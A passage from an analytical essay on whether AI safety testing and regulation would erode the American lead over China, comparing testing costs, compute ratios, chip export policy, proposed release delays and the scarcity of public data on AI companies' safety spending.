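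Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* reaches a similar figure by a different method. It puts the annual budgets of two nonprofit testing organisations, METR and Apollo Research, at about $5 million and $15 million, and assumes that a large company would pay $25 million for similar work. Training a model such as GPT-6 might cost at least $25 billion, so testing would add a tenth of a percent to the cost. According to people at AI companies cited in the essay, staff, complexity and delay would raise this to about 1 percent. A later round of rules, such as outside audits, might add another 1 percent.

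The essay assumes that the United States has ten times as much computing power as China, and that this is worth a lead of one to two years. Raising American training costs by 2 percent would reduce the ratio from 10 to about 9.8. If each tenfold advantage is worth one to two years, the lead would shrink by about three to six days.

Chip exports could affect the American lead in computing power far more than safety rules would. The essay cites projections by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that the United States would add 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026 if there were no smuggling, and ten times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate. Allowing direct sales of advanced chips could reduce the ratio to about two. Yet some officials who oppose safety rules because of China, including David Sacks, have supported such sales, arguing that the United States wins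 if the world depends on American technology. Their position is coherent, but if these estimates are right, they are willing to give up much more of the lead for exports than for safety.

Both estimates come from supporters of safety regulation, and both cover fairly light rules. But Amodei's proposed law would impose a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, between a quarter and three-eighths of an eight-month lead, each time a much stronger model was ready to help build the next. Companies could do other work during the wait, so they would lose less than the full period. China might also slow down a little, because its companies learn from American releases. Arbel and Tokson note that DeepSeek released R1 only four months after OpenAI had shown, with its o1 model, that the approach worked. Even so, a delay of this size is harder to dismiss than a 1 percent increase in training costs.

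How much safety work reduces a country's lead therefore depends on the kind of work. A government that fears China could require tests and stronger security while losing very little of its lead, but long delays would force it to decide how much of that lead it was willing to give up.

### Missing figures on safety spending

The most direct evidence would be a record of how each company's safety spending changes when a new rival catches up, but companies disclose too little to show this. Amodei writes that Anthropic has always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying, addressing and informing the public about AI risks, but that phrase gives no figure and no definition that another company could use. In July 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control superintelligence. It dissolved the team less than a year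 later, and Fortune reported that the team had never received that share.

Even accurate budgets would be hard to interpret. The same researchers may make a model both safer and more useful, and a company could raise its safety spending only because its models had become more dangerous. A company also has one safety budget for all its rivals. It can't spend 10 percent on safety against Google and 5 percent against DeepSeek, so a researcher would have to look for changes over time.

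The release of R1 in January 2025 offered one way to test whether a rival's identity matters, because it made a Chinese company appear much closer to the frontier than many Americans had thought. A researcher could compare how long American laboratories tested their models before and after that release, and then do the same for a surprise release by an American competitor. If testing shortened more after R1 than after an equally impressive American model, the rival's identity would be a plausible reason. The comparison would need the dates on which each model was finished, outside testers gained access to it, and the company released it. Companies announce release dates but rarely publish when a model was finished.
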